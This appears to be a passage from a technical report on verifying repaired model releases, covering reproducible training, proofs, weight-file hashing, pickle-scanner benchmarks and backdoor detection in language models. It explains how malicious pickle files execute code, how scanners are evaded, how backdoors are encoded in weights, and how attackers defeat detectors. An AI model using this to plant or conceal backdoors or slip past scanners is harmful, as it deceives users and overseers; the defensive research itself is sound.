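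Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, which built a library to remove these differences. The library adds numbers in a fixed order on every processor and always rounds after both the multiplication and the addition. It treats extremely small numbers as zero because Apple's GPUs do. Random numbers depend only on a seed and a position, and the order of the training data stays the same however many GPUs share the work.

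They used the library to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. They published the data, a digest of the model's state after every step, and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat a step on a single GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the resulting digest with the published one.

Repeatability made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software on the same cluster. On a single machine with eight GPUs, training was 6.8 times slower, or 12.2 times slower with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit numbers in much of the calculation to limit the slowdown, but the model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit version trained on the same data. Computing the digest added about 6 seconds to every step, which reduced the cluster's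 speed by a further 22%. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this delay by hashing on the GPU.

At these speeds, one of the cluster's GPUs would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and more than two years to repeat the run. The plan is therefore to share the 80,957 steps among many auditors. Repeating only some of the steps can miss a change, as can checking only a sample of a quantised file. If somebody inserted undisclosed data in one step, auditors who repeat a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of finding it. Repeating every step would expose the undisclosed data, but it would not show whether the published data are harmful.

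The experiment is good evidence that a small model's training can be repeated exactly, but it covers training from scratch rather than a repair. Because the library is proprietary, auditors who use it also have to trust Gensyn's code. A repair is much shorter than a full training run. If the fivefold slowdown also applied to fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter assistant, a ten-hour repair would take 50 hours, and confirming it on a second platform would take about as long. The company could avoid the slowdown by using deterministic mode on two identical platforms, but one attack might then compromise both.

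Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates answers during training and learns from their scores. If one word of an answer changes, the data for the next step change too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which traced most of this variation to the number of requests that a server processes together. Its engineers stopped that number from affecting the output and got 1,000 identical runs from an 8-billion-parameter model, but the server lost about 61.5% of its throughput. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, reduced the loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

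The number of GPUs that share a model can also change its output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that keeps the output the same when this number changes, and makes the software that generates answers agree exactly with the software that trains on them. Many models may give repeatable results without special methods if the hardware and software stay fixed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results under these conditions, except for some models quantised to whole numbers.

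### Proving a result without repeating the training

An outsider cannot repeat a repair if a company keeps the model's weights or customer data private. The company can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. Checking the proof takes little work, but producing it takes far more computation than the original calculation.

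*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step repair would take more than ten days, and the assistant is a much larger model.

Fine-tuning with an adapter changes fewer weights, so there is less to prove. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe proofs that a model came from a public starting point through a declared training program, using a dataset whose digest the trainer had fixed in advance, and conclude that this is feasible today. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents proofs that cover every stage of adapter training for models with billions of parameters, but leaves shorter proving times and lower hardware requirements to future work. For a repair, such a proof would link the adapter to the declared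 data more firmly than a platform's signature could, but it would not show that the data were clean or that the adapter fixed the leak.

Liang and colleagues leave out the training process and prove how the finished model performs. The steps are in an order that prevents cheating:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, for example how readily the model produces a forbidden answer.
2. The company commits to the weights by sending a short cryptographic value that fits only those weights.
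3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The company runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights gave the reported score.

The company cannot change the weights after seeing the test, so it cannot train the model to pass those particular texts. This is useful for checking a repaired model, because an auditor could test version 3 on new variants of the trigger phrase without receiving the weights.

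Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover the network's main operations, measured separately on 512-token texts, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof uses a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy might behave slightly differently from the deployed model. The proof covers only the texts the auditor chose, so it would not reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

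### The cost of hashing a large model again

Most users will only check that their files match the signed digests, which takes much less computation than any rebuild or proof. *Sentry* reports that an 8.6-gigabyte language model took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that speed, the 18 gigabytes in the example would take just under a minute. That is acceptable once per release but inconvenient if a server has to check the model every time it starts.

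An ordinary hash function processes a file from beginning to end, because each step needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once on a GPU and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The highest figure is for SHA3, which is slow on CPUs. OMS uses SHA-256 by default, which many CPUs have special instructions for. With SHA-256, hashing on the main test GPU was at most 30 times as fast as on a CPU.

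The method used only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for the 8.6-gigabyte model, and signing the result took about 9 milliseconds. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, so the speed for much larger models is extrapolated.

Hashing on the GPU also improves security. If a server checks a file on disk and then loads it, an attacker may be able to change it in between. The system in *Sentry* checks the weights once they are in GPU memory, just before use. But the Merkle tree gives a different digest from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the publisher has to sign the tree's digest as well. The tokenizer, configuration and chat template are not part of the weights, so they still need an ordinary check.

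*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two researchers at Intel, proposes a similar design for GPUs from several makers. It claims that the design cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The first claim is plausible, but the second can apply only to data already on the GPU. The paper says the connection to the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds and moving the whole model takes at least 3 seconds. Reading the model from disk may take even longer.

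Both designs can measure a small update without starting again. The four shards in the example contain about 1.7 million blocks of 8,192 bytes. If a patch changes one block, the publisher rehashes that block and about 21 digests on the path to the top of the tree. *Sentry* also supports lattice hashing, in which the digest of the whole is a sum of the blocks' digests. The publisher subtracts the old block's digest and adds the new one:

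new total = old total − digest(old block) + digest(new block)

How much hashing this saves depends on the repair. A fine-tune that changes every weight in the third shard changes a quarter of the blocks. The backdoor patch by Kim and colleagues affects 23 layers, so most of the model would probably need rehashing.

The saving also depends on the old digests still matching the unchanged blocks. The publisher can assume they do if it has protected the files since it last hashed them. But a server that loads the model from a disk an attacker might have reached has to hash the whole model, even if the update changed only one block, because the attacker may have altered a block that the patch didn't touch.

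## How weight-file scanners work and how they perform in tests

A digest shows whether a file has changed, but not whether it is safe to load. Scanners look for code that a model file would run, and restricted loaders stop such code from running. On a set of test files that several research groups have used, two common scanners missed 6% and 11% of the malicious files. Two restricted loaders stopped all the malicious files but also blocked 20% and 38% of the harmless models. A publisher who releases repaired weights as safetensors avoids most of this trade-off, but still has to check the code, configuration and templates that come with the weights.

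### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. The interpreter keeps its working values on a stack, and instructions add values to the top or remove them. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most of them build plain data such as numbers, text and lists. A few import a Python function or class by name, call it, or change an existing object.

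Python needs those few to rebuild anything more complicated than plain data. A calendar date is a harmless example. A pickle file can rebuild 7 October 2026 in five steps:

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Fetches the class `date` from Python's `datetime` module | `date` |
| Add numbers | Puts 2026, 10 and 7 on top | `date`, 2026, 10, 7 |
| Group | Combines the three numbers | `date`, (2026, 10, 7) |
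| Call | Takes both items off and calls `date` with the numbers | The finished date |
| Stop | Returns the finished date to the program | Empty |

The format does not limit the import to functions that build data. If a file named Python's `print` function and supplied the word "hello", loading the file would print "hello" on the screen. A malicious file names a function that can run commands on the computer with the same permissions as the program that loads the file.

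A PyTorch model file is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. A scanner therefore has to unpack the archive correctly before it can check the contents.

### Denylist and allowlist scanners

A static scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. It identifies the functions the file would import and checks their names against a list.

PickleScan and ModelScan rely mainly on denylists of dangerous functions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies PickleScan as a hybrid because the scanner also has a list of safe functions. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded files and displays the result as "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". ModelScan covers some formats besides pickle, including TensorFlow's SavedModel.

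A denylist is always incomplete, because Python has a huge number of libraries and any of them may contain a function that can run code. A scanner also can't infer much about a function's purpose from its name. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Files for YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker can use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

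Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, rejects every import that is not on its allowlist. The company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* defines a safe import as one that cannot run code, read or change parts of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of deserialisation. The company built the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones, but the malicious files were synthetic, made by adding harmful code to ordinary models.

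Qin and colleagues got a very different result when they tested Fickling with its default list, which permits only a few built-in types. It raised false alarms on 99.6% of the harmless files it could scan. Operators should check which list is active before judging the tool.

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, tries to determine how a file uses a function. It follows the pickle instructions but replaces risky imports and calls with placeholders, so the dangerous functions never run. It then selects the steps that involve placeholders and uses a language model to assess whether they look like normal model loading. For one malicious file, this selection reduced 258 recorded steps to two.

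### Scanners that run the file

A dynamic scanner loads the file in isolation and watches what happens. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe ModelShield, which works in four steps:

1. It identifies the file format and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image.
2. It loads the model in a separate process with limited memory and processor time, and where possible runs it on the input.
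3. It records system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, for example. It links each call to the model operation that caused it.
4. It compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

The third step is necessary because loading an ordinary model can cause thousands of system calls. The patterns also cover sequences of actions. Sending data to an outside address triggers an alarm if it follows the reading of a password file and the amount of data is similar, but reading the file alone does not.

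Half of ModelShield's scans took 12.3 seconds or less, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. PickleScan takes about 0.17 seconds per file, according to Ohayon and colleagues. ModelShield's extra time hardly matters for a single release.

A dynamic scanner can detect only behavior that occurs during the test. In Ali and Case's experiment, five malicious files did nothing at first because the test computer lacked a Python package they needed, and four did nothing because they were written for Windows. Dynamic scanning also requires running code that may be malicious, so the test machine should hold no customer data or signing keys, and the operator should reset it after each scan.

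### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader replaces Python's normal pickle interpreter and checks each import while the file loads. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, permits only a short list of functions. Users can add to the list, but they must work out themselves which functions are safe.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories whose models were available only as pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one file used a function that the weights-only mode blocks. This pressures developers to turn the mode off, as the maintainers of flair, a text-analysis library, did so that their models would load.

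PickleBall, a loader developed by Kellas and colleagues, makes two lists for each library: one of permitted imports and a much shorter one of permitted calls. To make them, it analyses the library's source code to find which classes and functions are needed to rebuild the type of model the user expects. For flair, the lists contain 1,186 imports and 62 calls. If a file imports something else, PickleBall inserts a harmless stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it, so some models load even though the import list is incomplete.

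Creating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and checking them added less than a millisecond to a typical load. The lists need updating when the library changes.

PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so if an attacker has tampered with the library, the attacker's functions could end up on PickleBall's list of permitted functions. Ohayon and colleagues raise this objection, but it is not specific to PickleBall, because a user who runs such a library is already running the attacker's code. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge a more relevant limit, which is that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way.

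### Learned detection

SafePickle, from Ohayon and colleagues, replaces the lists with a trained classifier. It calculates the share of each kind of instruction in a file and learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. The classifier needs no rules for particular libraries and takes under a millisecond. But it does not use function names, and Ohayon and colleagues have not yet tested it against files whose mixture of instructions has been deliberately altered.

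### Test results compared

Most of the results below come from tests on the 84 malicious and 252 benign files that Kellas and colleagues collected. Scanners only flag files, so for scanners the last column gives the result if the operator refuses every flagged file.

| Tool | Type | Tested by | Malicious / benign files | Detected or stopped | False alarms | Benign models that still load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
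| PickleScan | Mainly denylist | Ali and Case | 84 / 252 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 236 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | Kellas and colleagues | 84 / 252 | 89.3% | 6.3% | 236 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Ali and Case | 84 / 252 | 2.4% | 100% | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | Kellas and colleagues | 84 / 252 | 52.4% | 0% | 252 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | Ali and Case | 84 / 252 | 56.0% | 0% | 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 84 / 252 | 100% | 37.7% | 157 |
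| PickleBall | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 84 / 252 | 100% | 20.2% | 201 |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | Learned | Ohayon and colleagues | 82 / 255 | 93.0% | 39.2% | About 155 |
| SafePickle, on its developers' files | Learned | Ohayon and colleagues | 79 / 648 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| DITTO | Static, with a language model | Qin and colleagues | 92 / 959 | 100% | 0.7% | About 952 |

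The low detection rates of the dynamic scanners are partly due to the test files. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, mostly just printing text. Four had defects that stopped them from working, and one was a harmless model with the wrong label. Excluding these 28 leaves 56 files with working harmful code. ModelShield detected 47 of them, and 52 (93%) after Ali and Case installed the missing packages. An operator may still want to know about a file that prints a message, because a weight file has no reason to do that. A static scanner or restricted loader is better for finding such files.

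Fickling flagged every harmless file and almost no malicious ones, which is worse than chance. Ali and Case report that it crashed on some files and could not read PyTorch archives, so the figures probably reflect these failures more than its allowlist. Results for ModelScan conflict. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every benign file in nearly the same collection, whereas both of the other groups report that it passed 236 of 252. The difference may come from how each group ran the tool or read its output.

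The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which models are tested. All 95 models that the weights-only mode refused came from four of the 16 libraries. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on a different set of harmless files, it flagged 177 of the 697 it could scan, or 25%. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own models before choosing a tool.

How much training helped SafePickle also depended on the test files. Its false-alarm rate was about 3% on files from its own collection, but 39% for the same classifier on files from Kellas and colleagues. The 3% is uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 16 malicious and 130 benign files.

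DITTO has the best figures in the table, but its developers ran the test, and 83 of the 92 malicious files come from the older collection. Earlier detection tools had found most of that collection's malicious files on Hugging Face, so it probably contains too few files that are hard to detect.

Attackers can also adapt to scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that its strongest attack had a 63% evasion rate across scanners and also got past PyTorch's default restricted loader. Scanners can have flaws too. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) records one in PickleScan that also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner, and GitLab lists three more that the developers fixed in PickleScan 0.0.31.

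A clean scan or a successful restricted load is useful evidence that a pickle file is safe, but not proof. A company that has to load a pickle file from an outside source should use an isolated machine, even after a clean scan.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but on a public hub it can mean that nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a hub has 100,000 files, of which 40 are malicious. This is close to the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, where ModelShield detected 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploads. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones gives these results:

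| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Harmless files | 1,000 | 98,960 | 99,960 |
| All files | 1,038 | 98,962 | 100,000 |

Only 38 of the 1,038 alarms are correct, or 3.7%. The general formula, with *p* for the share of malicious files, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is

share of alarms that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

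A clean result is more informative, because about one in 49,000 files that pass the scan is malicious, compared with one in 2,500 of all files scanned.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. A test with 252 harmless files is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the scanner raises no false alarms in the test, its true rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

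ModelTracer, for example, raised no false alarms on the 252 benign files in the table. But Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in earlier research were harmless. Pradhan and colleagues say ModelTracer found 14 malicious models among 12,793 on Hugging Face. If both figures describe the same scan, it wrongly flagged about 74 models, a false-alarm rate of only 0.6%.

The company in the example has nine files to check. It can use a strict allowlist because even several false alarms would take only a few hours to investigate. On a hub, the same setting would overwhelm reviewers, and users who see many false warnings are likely to start ignoring them.

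### The case for replacing pickle with safetensors

All these tools are meant to separate good function calls from bad ones. A safetensors file contains no function calls, only a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Kellas and colleagues note that independent reviewers have audited the format. Trail of Bits, which makes a pickle scanner, says that avoiding pickle entirely is the best protection.

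The main argument for keeping pickle is convenience. A pickle file can store a whole model object, including settings and custom parts. A safetensors file stores only the weights, so the user has to get the code for the network's design from somewhere else. Kellas and colleagues expect pickle to remain in use for this reason, and it is still common on model hubs.

The inconvenience is small for a standard language model, such as the assistant in the example, because common libraries already contain the code. The publisher of an unusual research model may have to rewrite its loading program. During an urgent repair, it might be quicker to keep the old format with a restricted loader and convert the model in the next release.

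Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires loading it once. The company should load it on an isolated machine with a restricted loader, save the arrays in the new format, and check that every number is unchanged.

A release still contains pickle after its weights are converted if the publisher keeps the old file alongside the new one. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often do this for users with older software. They also found fine-tuned models with an extra pickle file that stores the training settings. According to Ohayon and colleagues, the popular transformers library writes such a file automatically. A company that starts with a release free of pickle files can therefore add one by accident when it fine-tunes the model to fix a fault.

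The safetensors format prevents a file from running code when it loads, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. They can also contain the hidden bytes of a harmful program, although other code would have to extract and run it.

### Code and instructions outside the weights

Safetensors files do not store the network's design, so some models come with their own Python files. If the user lets the loading library run these files, they can do anything an ordinary program can. A scanner that examines only pickle instructions does not check this code. The company should review it like any other source code, copy the approved version into its own release, and prevent the library from downloading a newer one.

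Configuration files are usually plain text, but the loading program may use them to choose which class to build or which other files to open. Arif and colleagues' attack used configuration data together with wrapper scripts, so checking each file separately might miss it. A reviewer should compare the configuration with the last approved version and check what each changed setting does in the software that reads it.

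A GGUF file stores its weights without pickle, but scanners can miss an altered chat template inside it, as they did in Fogel and colleagues' experiment. Such a template changes the model's input without attacking the computer, so the publisher has to compare the template's text with the approved version.

Other formats store more than numbers and have had flaws in their loaders. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for saving models made with the scikit-learn library. Each flaw let a model file run code when loaded, even though both projects base their security claims on storing models as data. Nobody had previously registered a vulnerability in Keras's own format or its safe mode, but that was weak evidence of safety because few people may have looked for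 one.

ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and TensorFlow's SavedModel also allow operations that attackers could misuse in certain settings. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that did so. A scanner has to understand each file's format, and the operator also has to keep the loading library up to date.

### What to scan after each fix

The choice of fix determines which new files appear and which checks are useful.

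| Fix | What to check | Likely oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Every file in the old version, with current scanner rules | A pickle file that later versions no longer contain |
| Weight patch | The changed shard and the rebuilt quantised copy | An old chat template inside the quantised copy |
| Adapter | The adapter's weights and configuration | A second copy of the adapter in pickle format |
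| Continued training | The starting model before the run, and all new files after it | Saved training settings or a temporary checkpoint |
| Retraining from another base model | The base model and any custom code before loading, and all new files afterwards | Code that the new base model downloads when it loads |
| New guardrail classifier or probe | Its weight file | A small scikit-learn model, which is often saved as a pickle |
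| Edited chat template | The separate file and the copy inside the GGUF file | Only one of the two copies contains the correction |
| Edited system prompt or filter list | The changed text, by hand or with a text comparison | A clean weight-file scan that staff take as approval of the prompt |

The scan should cover the whole release directory, because the fixing process may have left unexpected files there. Ali and Case point out that a file ending in `.bin` can be in any of several formats, so the scanner should identify a file's format from its contents rather than its name.

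The company also has to distinguish a clean result from a scan that did not work. In Qin and colleagues' first comparison, ModelScan produced a valid result for only 69.8% of the files. If the release software treats "no problem found" as a pass, it could approve a file that the scanner never read. The software should require confirmation that the scan finished.

### When a clean result expires

A scan result no longer applies once the file changes. The result for an unchanged file can also go out of date if the scanner gets new rules. It is still an accurate record of the old scan, but it doesn't cover attacks that only the new rules can detect.

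Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan version 0.0.30, which predates the fixes that GitLab lists for 0.0.31. Anyone who relies on a clean result from 0.0.30 should scan the file again. This is particularly important after a rollback, because the old files still match their signed digests but their scan results may be months or years out of date.

For some tools, the scan result depends on more than the scanner's version. DITTO takes its list of safe imports from the installed version of PyTorch and uses a language model for the final judgement, so changing either can alter the result. A dynamic scanner's result can also change after someone installs another package. The signed scan statement should therefore list the main software on the test machine as well as the scanner's rules.

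If an unchanged file passes the new scan, the company can issue a new scan statement without signing the model again. If the file fails, the company should stop loading it while someone investigates. If the alarm is correct, the company has to block the file's digest.

### Why to scan before signing

Signing software hashes a file without needing to load it, so it can sign a malicious file without producing an error. Once the company has signed and released that file, servers may load it automatically because the signature comes from an approved identity. A scan after release may find the problem, but some users may already have downloaded the file. Scanning before signing lets the company stop the release while it still controls every copy.

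The scan must also cover the same bytes that the company signs, so the signing system should compare the digest in each scan result with the file's digest in the manifest and block signing if they differ. It should also block signing if any file in the directory has no scan result, which would catch a pickle file of training settings that the repair left behind.

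## Searching the weights for planted behaviour

A safetensors file that passes every scan for executable code can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor is made of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. Researchers have built tools that find many simple backdoors in language models without being given the trigger, but attackers who know how a tool works can often evade it. A company checking its own repair has an easier task, since it usually has the trigger, the faulty version and a clean earlier version.

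### How ordinary numbers can hold a backdoor

In a simplified, invented example, one unit of a network computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1.5), where *a* is 1 if the message contains "quartz" and *b* is 1 if it contains "ledger". The result is 0 for either word alone and 0.5 for both. If the next layer multiplies it by 40, the two words together add 20 to the score of a forbidden answer. The file stores only the numbers 1, 1, −1.5 and 40, which pass a format check because they have the right type and shape. In a real model, training spreads such a rule over many weights, so nobody can find it by reading them one at a time.

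### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models. Running the scanner requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

1. Give the model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Repeating this with 510 sampling settings produces 510 texts, many of them close to the poisoned examples.
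2. Find the strings that recur in these texts, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculate a score. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Put these ten in front of more questions. The model counts as backdoored if a candidate makes its answers to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of its code that has security flaws.

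The score of a candidate *x* is a weighted sum:

*L*(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*)

*A* measures how much the model attends to the candidate while it processes the question. *H* is mainly the randomness of the answer, and *D* is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. A real trigger tends to lower *A* because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, *H* because the planted answer has little randomness, and *D* because the normal answer becomes unlikely.

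Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. In the six backdoored models it missed, either step 2 had not isolated the trigger or step 3 had ranked it below tenth.

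The scanner is designed for fixed trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a trial of the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, with only one related text among 512 that the model generated freely. The trial used a single sampling setting and very short texts, so it did not test the full scanner. But when a trigger has no fixed wording, step 2 also has no repeated string to find.

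Other methods start from the planted answer. BAIT, a scanner from the US government's TrojAI programme, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to harmless questions. In a backdoored model, the first word of a planted answer makes the rest of that answer very likely even without the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that BAIT reached an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. This means that a random backdoored model scored higher than a random clean one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

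*From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The training changes the weights, so a publisher should try it only on a spare copy.

### Inspecting internal activations

If the tester has examples of the trigger, a probe can measure how the backdoor changes the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers. The tester subtracts average activations to find a backdoor direction, as Kim and colleagues did for their patch. A new input scores highly if its activations lie far along that direction.

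The TrojAI teams trained such probes on 40 backdoored models. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes separated inputs that set it off from other inputs with a median AUC of 0.993. To check whether the probes had only learned to recognise the trigger's words, the teams repeated the test with the last word of the trigger added to the harmless inputs, and the median stayed the same. The average AUC was 0.998 for planted answers that came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 for those that could appear anywhere later in the text.

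### Comparing a model with its parent

A tester who has the clean parent can examine only what later training changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, and trained one of them in two ways. They also made a version of each that left as little trace as possible on prompts without the trigger, for 12 test cases in all. Their most successful method works on the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running state:

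1. Subtract the parent's matrix from the suspect's to get the change Δ*W*.
2. Split the change into simple parts, Δ*W* = Σ *σᵢuᵢvᵢ*ᵀ. Each part has an input pattern *vᵢ*, a direction *uᵢ* that the layer adds when the pattern occurs, and a strength *σᵢ*. Keep the four strongest.
3. Estimate which words the model would become more likely to write if a layer added each direction.
4. Read the ranked lists of words for anything that the training should not have taught.

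In 11 of the 12 cases, a word related to the planted behaviour ranked in the top ten of 72,558 words. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, "whale" ranked first.

Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked as well as comparing their weights for the plain whale backdoor. After Petrowitsch and colleagues trained away the trace on ordinary prompts, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed first in the weight comparison. An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by reordering the network's internal units, which changes almost every weight but leaves the model's behaviour the same. The output comparison still works in that case, so a tester should use both.

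Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same parent give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes:

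*z* = (score in the suspect − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest *z* was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. It failed when Khilar, acting as the attacker, penalised a high score during training, and the backdoor still worked every time.

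### Behavioural testing

Behavioural testing does not require a theory of how the backdoor works, but a tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a two-token trigger could be any of about 2.4 billion phrases.

Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes triggers easier to guess. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to ignore near misses.

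Clean models can also behave as if they had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that some learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which caused false alarms throughout the programme. Such a shortcut is not evidence of an attack, though a publisher may still want to fix it.

### Detection rates and their conditions

| Method | Models tested | Detection | False alarms | Main assumption |
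|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 47 backdoored, 13 clean | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | The model has memorised a fixed trigger phrase |
| BAIT | 125, about half backdoored | AUC 0.98 | Included in the AUC | The planted answer is a fixed text |
| TrojAI probes | 40 backdoored | Median AUC 0.993 for triggered inputs | Included in the AUC | The tester has examples of the trigger |
| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 backdoored, 6 clean | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after rescaling | The tester has the parent and at least five clean fine-tunes |
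| Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison | 12 backdoored, with control models | 11 of 12 | Refusal words also ranked high in some controls | The tester has the parent and can interpret the word lists |

The detection rates are not directly comparable because the researchers mostly built their own backdoors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their Llama 3.1 8B models, it detected 77%, compared with 83% for their own scanner. This comparison is approximate, since 77% of the 12 models listed is not a whole number.

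Backdoors that work less reliably can be harder to find. Four TrojAI detectors scored perfectly on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was below 0.05, so the effect depends on the task and the detector.

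Model size also limits weight scanning. The TrojAI programme did not cover models above about 7 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights alone works best on small models. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, which is the size of the assistant in the example.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

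In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find every backdoor. They considered a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer. Like most cryptography, their proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

The result covers any model if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the backdoor activates only for inputs that carry a valid one. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Comparing the model with a clean copy does not help, because the two give the same outputs on every input the tester can feasibly find. A tester who has the weights might notice the added check.

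When the tester also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only certain methods that learn from random features. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. Khilar lists later extensions to pretrained image models and to a class of deep feedforward networks. All of them assume an attacker who constructs the weights, not one who only poisons training data.

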